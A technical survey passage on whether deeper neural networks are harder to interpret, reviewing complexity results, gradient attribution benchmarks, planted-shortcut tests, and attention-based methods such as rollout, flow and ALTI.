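The theorem shows that for every $t \ge 1$, the minimum-change question for networks with $3t + 3$ layers is at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[$t$] and lies in W(Maj)[$3t + 7$]. The question for 6 layers ($t = 1$) therefore lies in W(Maj)[10], while the question for 36 layers ($t = 11$) is at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[11]. If each level of this hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below, networks with 36 layers are strictly less interpretable than networks with 6. Under the same assumption, the theorem separates networks with $3t + 3$ layers from those with $9t + 27$, so 12-layer networks have to be compared with 54-layer ones.

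The theorem assumes that the hierarchy is strict, which nobody has proved, and that the number of digits in each weight grows at most logarithmically with the number of neurons. It also concerns only the first question. Under these assumptions, that question becomes harder with depth, but even with 6 layers it is at least as hard as any problem in the lowest level of the hierarchy, so a small $k$ probably doesn't make it easy for a 6-layer model either.

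The theorem leaves most of the problem open for approximate attribution, because it is about exact answers for the most difficult network of each depth. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases among their limitations, and training may produce much easier networks. A gradient also takes only one backward pass to compute, so the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The more important question is how inaccurate the gradient's score is, and the theorem doesn't measure error. The paper does consider approximation for the counting question. A fast algorithm can estimate the count to any chosen relative precision for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks. Here too, a few layers are enough, because they can encode any logical formula, and an estimate good enough to tell zero from one would reveal whether the formula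 can be true.

How hard a model is to explain also depends on the question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the approach from single predictions to whole models. Finding the smallest set of features that suffices for every input was easier than finding the smallest set for one input in neural networks, but harder in linear models.

### Three language models with 3, 4 and 16 layers

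Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, compared gradient methods on an LSTM with 3 layers, a QRNN with 4 and a Transformer with 16, all trained on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. A QRNN, or quasi-recurrent network, replaces most of an LSTM's step-by-step computation with convolutions over neighbouring words. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy samples and integrated gradients with 100 steps. To get one score per word, they multiplied each gradient by the word's embedding and added up the result, so their plain gradient is what the previous section called gradient times input.

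Ding and Koehn's first test uses grammatical agreement. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next word should be a plural verb such as "are". The plural noun "companies" is a *cue* for this prediction, while the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" are *attractors*, which could mislead the model into predicting "is". If the model predicts a plural verb, an attribution passes when the highest cue score exceeds the highest attractor score. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the highest attractor score must exceed the highest cue score. The choice of verb also depends on meaning, so they replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural. They built a similar test for the gender of pronouns.

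The Transformer, the deepest model, did well on this test. With SmoothGrad, it passed in 84 per cent of cases on newspaper sentences and 96 per cent on longer documents. The LSTM's best results were 82 and 80 per cent, and the QRNN's were 70 and 74 per cent. On sentences built from templates, the Transformer's best result was slightly higher than the LSTM's for gender (99 against 98 per cent) but lower for number (90 against 95 per cent).

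Ding and Koehn suggest that the gap is large on long documents because gradients in the recurrent networks fade over many time steps, while attention connects distant words directly. The number of layers therefore probably has little to do with the gap.

The test measures plausibility, since it assumes that a model relies on the grammatically relevant nouns. To measure faithfulness, Ding and Koehn made two changes that should not affect how the model decides, and correlated the scores from before and after each change. The first change replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The second replaced the model with a smaller copy made by *distillation*, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The students had 2 layers for the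 LSTM, 3 for the QRNN and 4 for the Transformer, with the same width as their teachers.

The table gives the average correlations on the template sentences when the model predicted the expected number or gender.

| Model and method | Changed nouns, number | Changed nouns, gender | Smaller copy, number | Smaller copy, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.082 |
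| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.453 | 0.071 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.435 |
| QRNN, gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.144 | 0.063 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.219 | 0.104 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.598 | 0.656 |
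| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.450 | 0.310 |

The stability of the scores didn't track the number of layers. The QRNN has only one layer more than the LSTM, yet its scores were much less stable. The 16-layer Transformer's scores were about as stable as the LSTM's when the nouns changed, and more stable when a smaller copy replaced the model, even though the copy had 12 fewer layers and 61 per cent fewer parameters. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent method for the LSTM, and SmoothGrad for the Transformer, so a method chosen for its consistency on the LSTM would usually not have been the most consistent on the Transformer.

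### Does a smaller copy decide in the same way?

The comparison with smaller copies measures faithfulness only if teacher and student reach their predictions in the same way. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, and in these experiments the student didn't match them closely. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.0 to 24.9 for the Transformer and from 37.7 to 42.0 for the LSTM.

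Even if the teacher's and student's outputs matched perfectly, faithful scores should differ when the two models rely on different words. For example, both might label "a handsome, gripping drama" positive, the teacher because of "handsome" and the student because of "gripping". Scores can also match without being faithful. A method that scored each word by its number of letters would give the same scores for both models but reveal nothing about either.

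Ding and Koehn also ran the noun tests on the students themselves. With one layer fewer, the QRNN scored much higher under integrated gradients. Its pass rate on the agreement test rose from 80 to 98 per cent for number and from 77 to 97 per cent for gender, and its correlation after changing nouns rose from 0.448 to 0.733 for number and from 0.499 to 0.891 for gender. The Transformer lost 12 layers and its scores changed much less, so the QRNN's gains are not clear evidence that fewer layers improve scores. With SmoothGrad, the Transformer's pass rates rose by at most two percentage points, and its correlation after changing nouns rose from 0.775 to 0.932 for gender but fell from 0.604 to 0.569 for number.

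Distillation also changes more about a model than its number of layers. A 4-layer Transformer of the same shape as the student, but trained without a teacher, had a perplexity of 29.0, compared with the student's 24.9. Some of the QRNN's improvement may therefore have come from the training.

A more recent study provides a better check on the assumption, though it uses separately trained models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, wanted to know when an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, the smallest with half a billion parameters. In their main test, the models read a passage and answered a true-or-false question about it. For a model's probabilities of the two answers, the study defines

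$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus i)$$

where $x \setminus i$ is the prompt without sentence or word $i$. The attribution $\Delta\ell_i$ is an actual change in the output. If two models disagree about it, they really do react differently to the deletion, so the disagreement can't be an error of the attribution method.

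Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Repeated measurements of the same model gave at least 0.913, so most of the disagreement isn't noise. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and the same architecture agreed most, at 0.826 for deleting sentences. The figure was 0.561 for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers. But the two Llama models also share much of their training, so the difference between these pairs is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

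Chlenski and colleagues summarize this as models agreeing on answers but not on reasons, but part of the contrast comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false". Two models that mostly answer correctly will have correlated predictions across such a mixed set. Among the "true" questions, the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. Among the "false" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. The gap between agreement on outputs and agreement on reasons therefore almost disappears when the two groups are separated, but the moderate agreement on reasons remains.

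This means that even a perfectly faithful attribution could fall well short of full agreement in Ding and Koehn's test. A squared correlation of 0.168 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.41, lower than SmoothGrad achieved between the Transformer and its student. A student should resemble its teacher more than one company's model resembles another's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a correlation of 0.3 between teacher and student doesn't show whether the scores are wrong or the two models differ.

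High agreement between models is not much better as evidence. Among the open models, average attention weights had a median squared correlation of 0.904, so attention would look like an excellent explanation if judged by agreement. Yet one model's attention weights explained a median of about 0.5 per cent of the variation in another's deletion effects.

How well one model's attributions hold for another also depends on the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, its predictions were right 82 per cent of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 per cent of the time, and choosing at random 29 per cent. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's predictions were right 47 per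 cent of the time.

### Where in the network attributions begin to agree

Chlenski and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of five open models, matching layers by relative depth. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, they used the *logit lens*, which skips the later layers and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to the residual stream.

For slightly more than the first half of the network, the effects of deleting a sentence were barely correlated between models, with squared correlations of about 0.08 or less. These rose sharply between 55 and 70 per cent of the depth and reached about 0.40 at the output. For the size of the change that a deletion caused in the stream, the squared correlations were already 0.65 to 0.85 soon after the first layers, but fell to about 0.51 at the end. So the same deletions disturbed the models early on,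 but the disturbance pushed their answers in similar directions only later.

Some of the late agreement is unrelated to the answer, since random directions in the residual stream also reached about 0.11 at the output. The low early values may partly come from the logit lens, because early layers can hold information in directions that the output matrix doesn't decode. An exploratory repeat with a separately trained linear map for each layer did not change the results much.

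The pattern fits the two phases that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama, where the second half of the network mainly refines the prediction. It also means that a logit lens score from an early layer is a poor guide to how the full model uses a word. But the result is about layers within a model, so it doesn't show whether final attributions become less faithful as models get deeper.

### Changing only the number of layers

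To look at depth more directly, Ding and Koehn trained 21 smaller Transformers. They chose seven combinations of embedding size, feed-forward width and number of attention heads, and built versions of each with 2, 4 and 8 layers, changing nothing else.

Integrated gradients generally passed the agreement test more often in the deeper models. SmoothGrad did better in the shallower ones on newspaper sentences and mostly on the template sentences for number, but its performance on long documents hardly changed with depth. When Ding and Koehn changed nouns in the template sentences, the scores tended to be more stable in deeper models for integrated gradients and less stable for SmoothGrad. They report these trends only in plots and descriptions, call them "quite noisy", and warn against applying them to other configurations.

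The result from the largest model tested is a reason to take the warning seriously. At 16 layers, SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients in all four versions of the agreement test. Integrated gradients would have won clearly if SmoothGrad had kept getting worse with depth and integrated gradients had kept getting better. The 16-layer model was also wider than the small ones, so the reversal could come from its width, its depth or both.

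Adding layers changes how well a model works, even with the other settings fixed. In one of the seven combinations, going from 2 to 8 layers increased the parameter count from 26.6 million to 39.3 million and cut perplexity from 41.9 to 31.4. A better model may rely more consistently on the right nouns, and equally faithful attributions would then pass the agreement test more often. The gains for integrated gradients could therefore come as much from better models as from more faithful attributions.

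### Planted shortcuts in an LSTM and in BERT

Pass rates and correlations are hard to interpret when nobody knows which words a model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this by making models rely on words the researchers had chosen. They added training examples in which special tokens, absent from the original data, determined the label. They then compared a bidirectional LSTM with BERT on two sets of film reviews and one of online comments labeled for toxicity.

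Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on examples where only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained on data containing the shortcut were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data performed at chance.

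An attribution method should then rank the planted tokens highest. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, *precision* is the share of the $k$ top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. The table shows the reported precision, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
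| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The ranking of methods on the LSTM didn't hold for BERT, and for the gradient methods it reversed. Scoring words by the length of the gradient vector, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the label, was the worst method for the LSTM and nearly perfect for BERT. Integrated gradients went from best on the LSTM to joint worst on BERT when the baseline was zero. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, did about equally well on both.

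Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. This fits the work on shattered gradients, in which skip connections preserved structure that deep plain networks lost. Less noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because gradient times input uses the same gradients and became much worse. Multiplying BERT's gradients by its embeddings evidently removed useful information.

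Layer normalization may be responsible. BERT adds up its embeddings for word, position and segment and normalizes the sum before the first layer. If one multiplies all these sums by a positive number $\alpha$, normalization removes the change and the output stays the same. The gradient with respect to the sum at $\alpha x$ is then the gradient at $x$ divided by $\alpha$:

$$F(\alpha x) = F(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \nabla F(\alpha x) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \nabla F(x)$$

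Every sampled point on a straight line from zero would therefore produce the same ranking as gradient times input. The scores would also add up to zero rather than to the change in output, because the output changes only at the baseline. This would explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline and gradient times input had the same precision in all nine BERT tests, and why raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. If so, a single normalization step caused the failure, and it would also occur in a one-layer model.

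Gradient length worked well on BERT, but it is not the best choice for every Transformer. When Ding and Koehn tested SmoothGrad on newspaper sentences, it passed their agreement test in 84 per cent of cases when they multiplied gradients by embeddings, but in only 59 per cent when they used the length of the gradient vector. Their test requires a method to distinguish words that support a prediction from words that oppose it, which length cannot do because it has no sign. The shortcut test only requires a method to find the important words.

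Methods that found simple shortcuts could also do worse on more complex ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every shortcut that consisted of one token, but its precision fell to between 0.35 and 0.76 when the shortcut token had to appear with another one. Bastings and colleagues report results from a single training run per model and note that models of a different size or depth might behave differently. BERT and the LSTM also differ in pretraining, normalization, residual connections and the use of attention, any of which could have changed the ranking of the methods.

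### Masking words and retraining

One drawback of planted shortcuts is that a model may treat examples containing them differently from ordinary text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and tested attributions on the original data instead. They used eight datasets to compare RoBERTa-base, a pretrained 12-layer Transformer, with an LSTM that uses attention.

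Their procedure masks the 10 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest in each text, retrains the model on the masked data and measures its performance. It then computes new attributions for the retrained model, masks the next 10 per cent and repeats. If the attributions are faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking. Retraining exposes the model to masks, so a drop in performance is less likely to come merely from unfamiliar input.

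Computing new attributions after each retraining accounts for words that can replace one another, such as the two adjectives in "a handsome, gripping drama". Once "handsome" is masked throughout the data, the retrained model has to use "gripping", and the new attributions should identify it. On an artificial problem with sixteen features, four of them informative and interchangeable, the repeated procedure matched the correct order of removal, while computing attributions only once did worse. On diabetes medical records, only the repeated procedure detected that gradients were faithful.

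No method was consistently the most faithful. Both the task and the model affected which methods beat random masking and by how much, so the ranking again did not transfer. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

As in the other comparison, the two networks differed in more than depth. On the second of three artificial reading tasks, RoBERTa answered every question correctly, while the LSTM answered only 68 per cent correctly and so had learned only part of the task. On the medical records, RoBERTa did slightly worse than the LSTM. The records average more than 2,200 tokens, but RoBERTa received only the first 512. Its attributions therefore could not include evidence from later in the record.

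The procedure is also hard to apply to larger models. It needs a new round of training for every step, method and dataset, and Madsen and colleagues already expected difficulties with T5, a Transformer that Google released in 2019. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) presents a later version that fine-tunes the model only once, so that it can handle masked input. This version then masks the highest-ranked tokens step by step, checking each time that the input still resembles what the model has learned to process. Researchers who want to test an existing model as it stands can't use this version, because the fine-tuning changes the model.

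## Attention weights, from one attention layer to many

Attention weights need no extra computation to use as attributions, because a model with attention already computes them to make its prediction. They are never negative and add up to one, so they look like shares of credit for the input words. In 2019, researchers began to argue over whether to read them that way. The models in that dispute had a single attention layer. The same doubts apply more strongly to deep Transformers, because their layers mix information from different words.

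### The dispute over a single layer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied models in which a bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. One attention layer then combines the hidden states:

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}(\varphi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

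The function $\varphi$ compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$, such as an encoded question, and the last step turns the weighted sum into a prediction. The tasks were text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words roughly as other measures of importance do. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.4 with gradients and 0.3 with deletions. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both were about 0.1.

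Replacing the LSTM with a layer that transforms each word separately made the correlations much higher. The correlations with gradients rose to 0.69 on the film reviews and about 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. Part of this rise follows from how Jain and Wallace computed gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in the simpler model a word's gradient is its attention weight times a factor that doesn't involve the weights of other words. But they didn't hold the weights fixed when they deleted words, and the correlation with deletions also rose, by about 0.375 on average. In the LSTM, each hidden state already contains information from neighbouring words, so a weight on $h_t$ is not a weight on word $t$. This mixing of information therefore seems to have weakened the link between weights and words even with one attention layer.

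Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and returned a score of 0.01. They found weights that emphasized "was" instead and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. This may happen because $h_\alpha$ is a weighted sum of the hidden states. If all the hidden states are similar, any weights that add up to one will give nearly the same sum.

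Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. They found that the weights were a noisy guide to importance, and that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect of removing a weight better than the weight's size did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no single trained model had to produce all the alternatives. They therefore trained a second model to match the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. They found such models, but when they fixed the resulting attention weights in a simpler network, it performed poorly. They concluded that the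 earlier experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation.

How easily the weights can change also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained adversarial models of this kind for classification, but the procedure failed to find different weights for question answering and natural language inference. This failure is weak evidence that the original weights are faithful. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary must also reproduce the original model's mistakes, which pushes it toward the same patterns in the data and therefore toward similar attention.

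Part of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be unique. A second model may work differently from the first, as with Ding and Koehn's smaller copies, so its attention weights don't show that the first model's are unfaithful. Shuffling the weights within the same model is a more relevant test. If the output hardly changes, the precise weights did little to determine it, at least for that text.

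### From positions to words

From the second layer of a Transformer on, attention weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several positions. Suppose that in "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a position in the second layer attends to the position of "drama" with a weight of 0.6. If the vector there drew half its content from "unfulfilling" in the first layer, about 0.3 of that weight should be attributed to "unfulfilling", but this can't be seen from the second layer's weights.

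Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. To a large extent, they could still identify the original token at a position from its vector, although less so in deeper layers. A gradient-based measure also showed strong mixing with information from other tokens. These results are compatible because a vector can keep enough of a word to identify it while taking much of its content from elsewhere.

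Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights when the text is long. For each position, a head multiplies a row of $n$ weights, one per token, by a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. If $n$ is larger than $d$, the weights can change in some directions without changing the result. BERT-base has $d = 64$, so for a text of 300 tokens there are at least 300 − 64 − 1 = 235 such directions, even if the weights must still add up to one. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output and calling the rest *effective attention*. The proof does not depend on the number of layers, so it also applies to one-layer Transformers.

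### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. The first, *attention rollout*, has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W_l$.
2. Account for the residual connection by giving it half the weight: $A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents each position's own vector.
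3. Multiply the matrices of all layers: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for position $i$ in the last layer. Each route from that position back to the token contributes the product of its weights, and the score is the sum of these products. Rollout therefore treats attention weights as the proportions in which information mixes.

*Attention flow* treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position in the last layer. The narrowest pipe limits a single route, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity, so an algorithm has to find the largest total flow. This takes much more computation than rollout. For $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that computation grows in proportion to $Ln^2$ for rollout and $L^2n^4$ for flow. With 32 layers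 and 1,000 tokens, $Ln^2$ is 32 million and $L^2n^4$ is about $10^{15}$.

They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer that read the beginning of a sentence and predicted, with 96 per cent accuracy, whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure a word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between this change and the attention from the position used for classification.

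| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout to this layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow to this layer | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention lost most of its correlation in the second layer, as expected if mixing is the cause. Tracing the weights back to the input restored the correlation. But raw attention in the first layer was about as good as either method applied to all six layers, so following the later layers helped little on this task. The results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.52.

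The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, another six-layer model. On 100 film-review sentences, correlations with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.14 across all three methods. Gradients can themselves be unfaithful, so these low correlations don't show which scores were wrong, but they give little reason to prefer rollout over raw attention.

### What happens to rollout in a deep model

A two-token example shows how rollout changes with depth. Suppose that every layer has the same matrix, with the residual connection already included:

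$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In each layer, position 1 keeps 90 per cent of its own content and takes 10 per cent from position 2, while position 2 keeps 80 per cent of its own and takes 20 per cent from position 1. Each layer multiplies the difference between the rows by 0.7, so after $L$ layers it is $0.7^L$.

| Layers | Score of token 1 for position 1 | Score of token 1 for position 2 | Difference |
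|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 0.706 | 0.588 | 0.118 |
| 12 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.014 |
| 32 | 0.66667 | 0.66666 | 0.00001 |

At 32 layers, rollout assigns about 0.67 to token 1 and 0.33 to token 2 at both positions. If a model made a different prediction at each position, rollout would still assign the same scores for both predictions.

The late layers also barely affect the result. Each further layer only averages the existing rows, so it can't produce a score outside their range. In a 32-layer model whose first 12 layers had this matrix, the other 20 could have any attention pattern, and the score of token 1 would still be between 0.657 and 0.671.

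Attention flow has the same problem in this example. With nine or more layers, the maximum flow is 1.0 to token 1 and 0.9 to token 2, regardless of the starting position. This happens because enough layers provide so many routes that the low-capacity connections between the two positions no longer limit the total flow.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured the same effect in trained models, although these predicted a person's age from 72 medical measurements and did not process text. They trained Transformers with 3 to 20 layers and averaged the rollout matrices over the test data. To compare the rows, they used the Dobrushin coefficient

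$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

which is half the total difference between the two least similar rows. In the two-token example, it equals $0.7^L$. In the trained models, it fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra layers changed the rollout scores without making the predictions much better or worse.

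On average, the coefficient roughly halved with each layer, as it would if attention were uniform and the residual connection had a weight of one half. The convergence may therefore result largely from rollout's fixed residual weight, which reflects the assumption that attention contributes as much as the existing vector in every layer.

Rows that agree with each other can still favor some inputs over others. The common row was much less even in the trained models than in models with random weights, so training did affect it. Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with an approximation of SHAP and found that the two methods shared on average 50 to 78 per cent of their six highest-ranked measurements, but that their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. They do not regard rollout as a faithful attribution, because it leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the normalization and the content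 that attention moves.

### Models that generate text

Abnar and Zuidema's experiments used models in which every position could attend to every other. Language models that generate text have a *causal mask*, which stops a position from attending to later tokens. In the two-token example, position 1 can then attend only to itself, so its row becomes (1, 0). If position 2 keeps its row of (0.2, 0.8), its rollout score for token 1 after $L$ layers is

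$$1 - 0.8^L$$

The first token's share of the credit under rollout is 0.74 after 6 layers, 0.93 after 12 and 0.999 after 32. Information from the first token can reach later positions, but information from later positions can't reach the first. Rollout therefore gives almost all the credit to the first token in a deep model, even if each layer gives it only a modest weight. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias toward early tokens and recommended normalizing the weights by the number of positions each token can attend to.

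Rollout performed poorly in the one reported test on generative models. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a method that changes the model's attention to a token and measures the effect, adapted rollout by adding the target answer to the prompt and using only the attention from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. This metric compares scores with labeled parts of the input, so it measures plausibility. On images, rollout put large scores on the last two patches, which the paper suggests may be due to the mask. *AtMan* considered attention flow to require too much computation to test on large language models.

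### Including the vectors that attention moves

Attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector that a head takes from position $j$, position $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

A large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of each weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). BERT often gives large weights to the special tokens that mark the structure of the input, but they found that the vectors from these tokens were short and contributed little.

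Kobayashi and colleagues extended their measure to the rest of the attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). The residual connection adds the position's own vector to the sum. The scaling factor in layer normalization is known once the model has processed the input, so one can centre each term and divide it by this factor, and the terms still add up to the result, apart from a constant. They found that attention between tokens affected BERT's vectors less than people had assumed. Rollout therefore exaggerates the mixing between tokens by giving attention and the residual connection equal weight.

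More realistic proportions slow the convergence. If attention moved only a fifth as much content in the two-token example, the rows would be (0.98, 0.02) and (0.04, 0.96), and each layer would multiply their difference by 0.94. The difference would be 0.48 after 12 layers, 0.14 after 32 and 0.007 after 80. The slower convergence would help a great deal with BERT, but not much with an 80-layer model.

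*GlobEnc* (2022), by Modarressi and colleagues, also includes the residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward block, and combines the layers by rollout multiplication. The paper reports that its scores match gradient-based scores better than those of earlier methods, and that the match improved as more components were included. But gradient scores disagreed with planted shortcuts in several of the tests described earlier, so matching them is limited evidence of faithfulness.

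ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), changes how it measures each contribution. If the vector $y_i$ is the sum of contributions $z_{ij}$ from tokens $j$, the score before rescaling is

$$c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - z_{ij}\|_1\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is high if removing the contribution leaves little of the result. Suppose two tokens contribute $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which add up to $(3, 1)$. Their ordinary lengths are 4 and about 1.4, so a measure based on length gives the second token 26 per cent of the credit. ALTI gives it zero, because removing it leaves $(4, 0)$, whose entries add up to the same total of 4.

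ALTI then multiplies the layers' scores together, as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues reported that its explanations were more faithful than those from gradient methods. A version for translation models, ALTI+, traces contributions from both the source text and the translation produced so far. Researchers have used its scores to detect hallucinated translations, which is some evidence that the method is useful in practice.

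GlobEnc and ALTI still reduce each layer to a table of nonnegative numbers before combining it with the next. As a result, two contributions that cancel each other both receive credit if each looks important within its own layer, and the rows still converge after enough mixing. The later methods ALTI-Logit and DecompX are designed to avoid some of this information loss by tracking contributions to the output in more detail.

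### A proof for two-layer models

Correcting for depth would not be enough if attention patterns could mislead even in a very small model. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies this with Transformers that complete sequences of brackets. In a valid sequence such as "[()]", every closing bracket must match the most recent open one. People usually keep track of the open brackets with a stack, a list from which they remove the latest bracket when it closes, so one might expect the model to attend to the latest open bracket.

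Wen and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary. They considered two-layer Transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let $s(q, k)$ be the attention score, before the softmax, that the current bracket $q$ gives to an earlier bracket $k$. For an open bracket $a$ and its matching closing bracket $b$, perfect prediction at every length requires

$$s(q, a) - s(q, b) = s(q', a) - s(q', b)$$

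for all closing brackets $q$ and $q'$. The difference between the scores of a matching pair must be the same, whichever closing bracket the model has just read.

The proof adds more and more matching bracket pairs to the beginning of a sequence. These pairs are already closed, so they shouldn't affect what comes next. If each pair added a nonzero vector to the output of the second attention layer, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, and layer normalization would scale the sum down until nothing remained of the bracket that still needed closing. The model then couldn't predict the right closing bracket. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ must therefore cancel, which fixes the ratio of their attention weights and gives the condition above.

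This leaves many possible attention patterns, including completely uniform ones. If an open bracket contributes a vector $v$ and its closing bracket contributes $-v$, equal weights cancel the pair, and the attention weights don't show which brackets match. The proof that such solutions exist uses a six-layer feed-forward network after the second attention layer, and this network does much of the computation. In experiments, models with fixed uniform attention were more than 99 per cent accurate.

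Training also led to very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points, and all of them completed sequences of the training length with at least 97 per cent accuracy. The squared difference between two models' attention patterns, averaged over pairs, was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When they fixed the first layer to a simple encoding of type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depended heavily on how much freedom the rest of the model had.

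The theorem shows that an attention pattern can't establish by itself how the model solves the task, even with two layers. It doesn't show that every pattern is misleading, and Wen and colleagues note that interpretable patterns can still appear. Measuring vector lengths would not fully solve the problem, because $v$ and $-v$ have the same length, and only their sum shows that they cancel.

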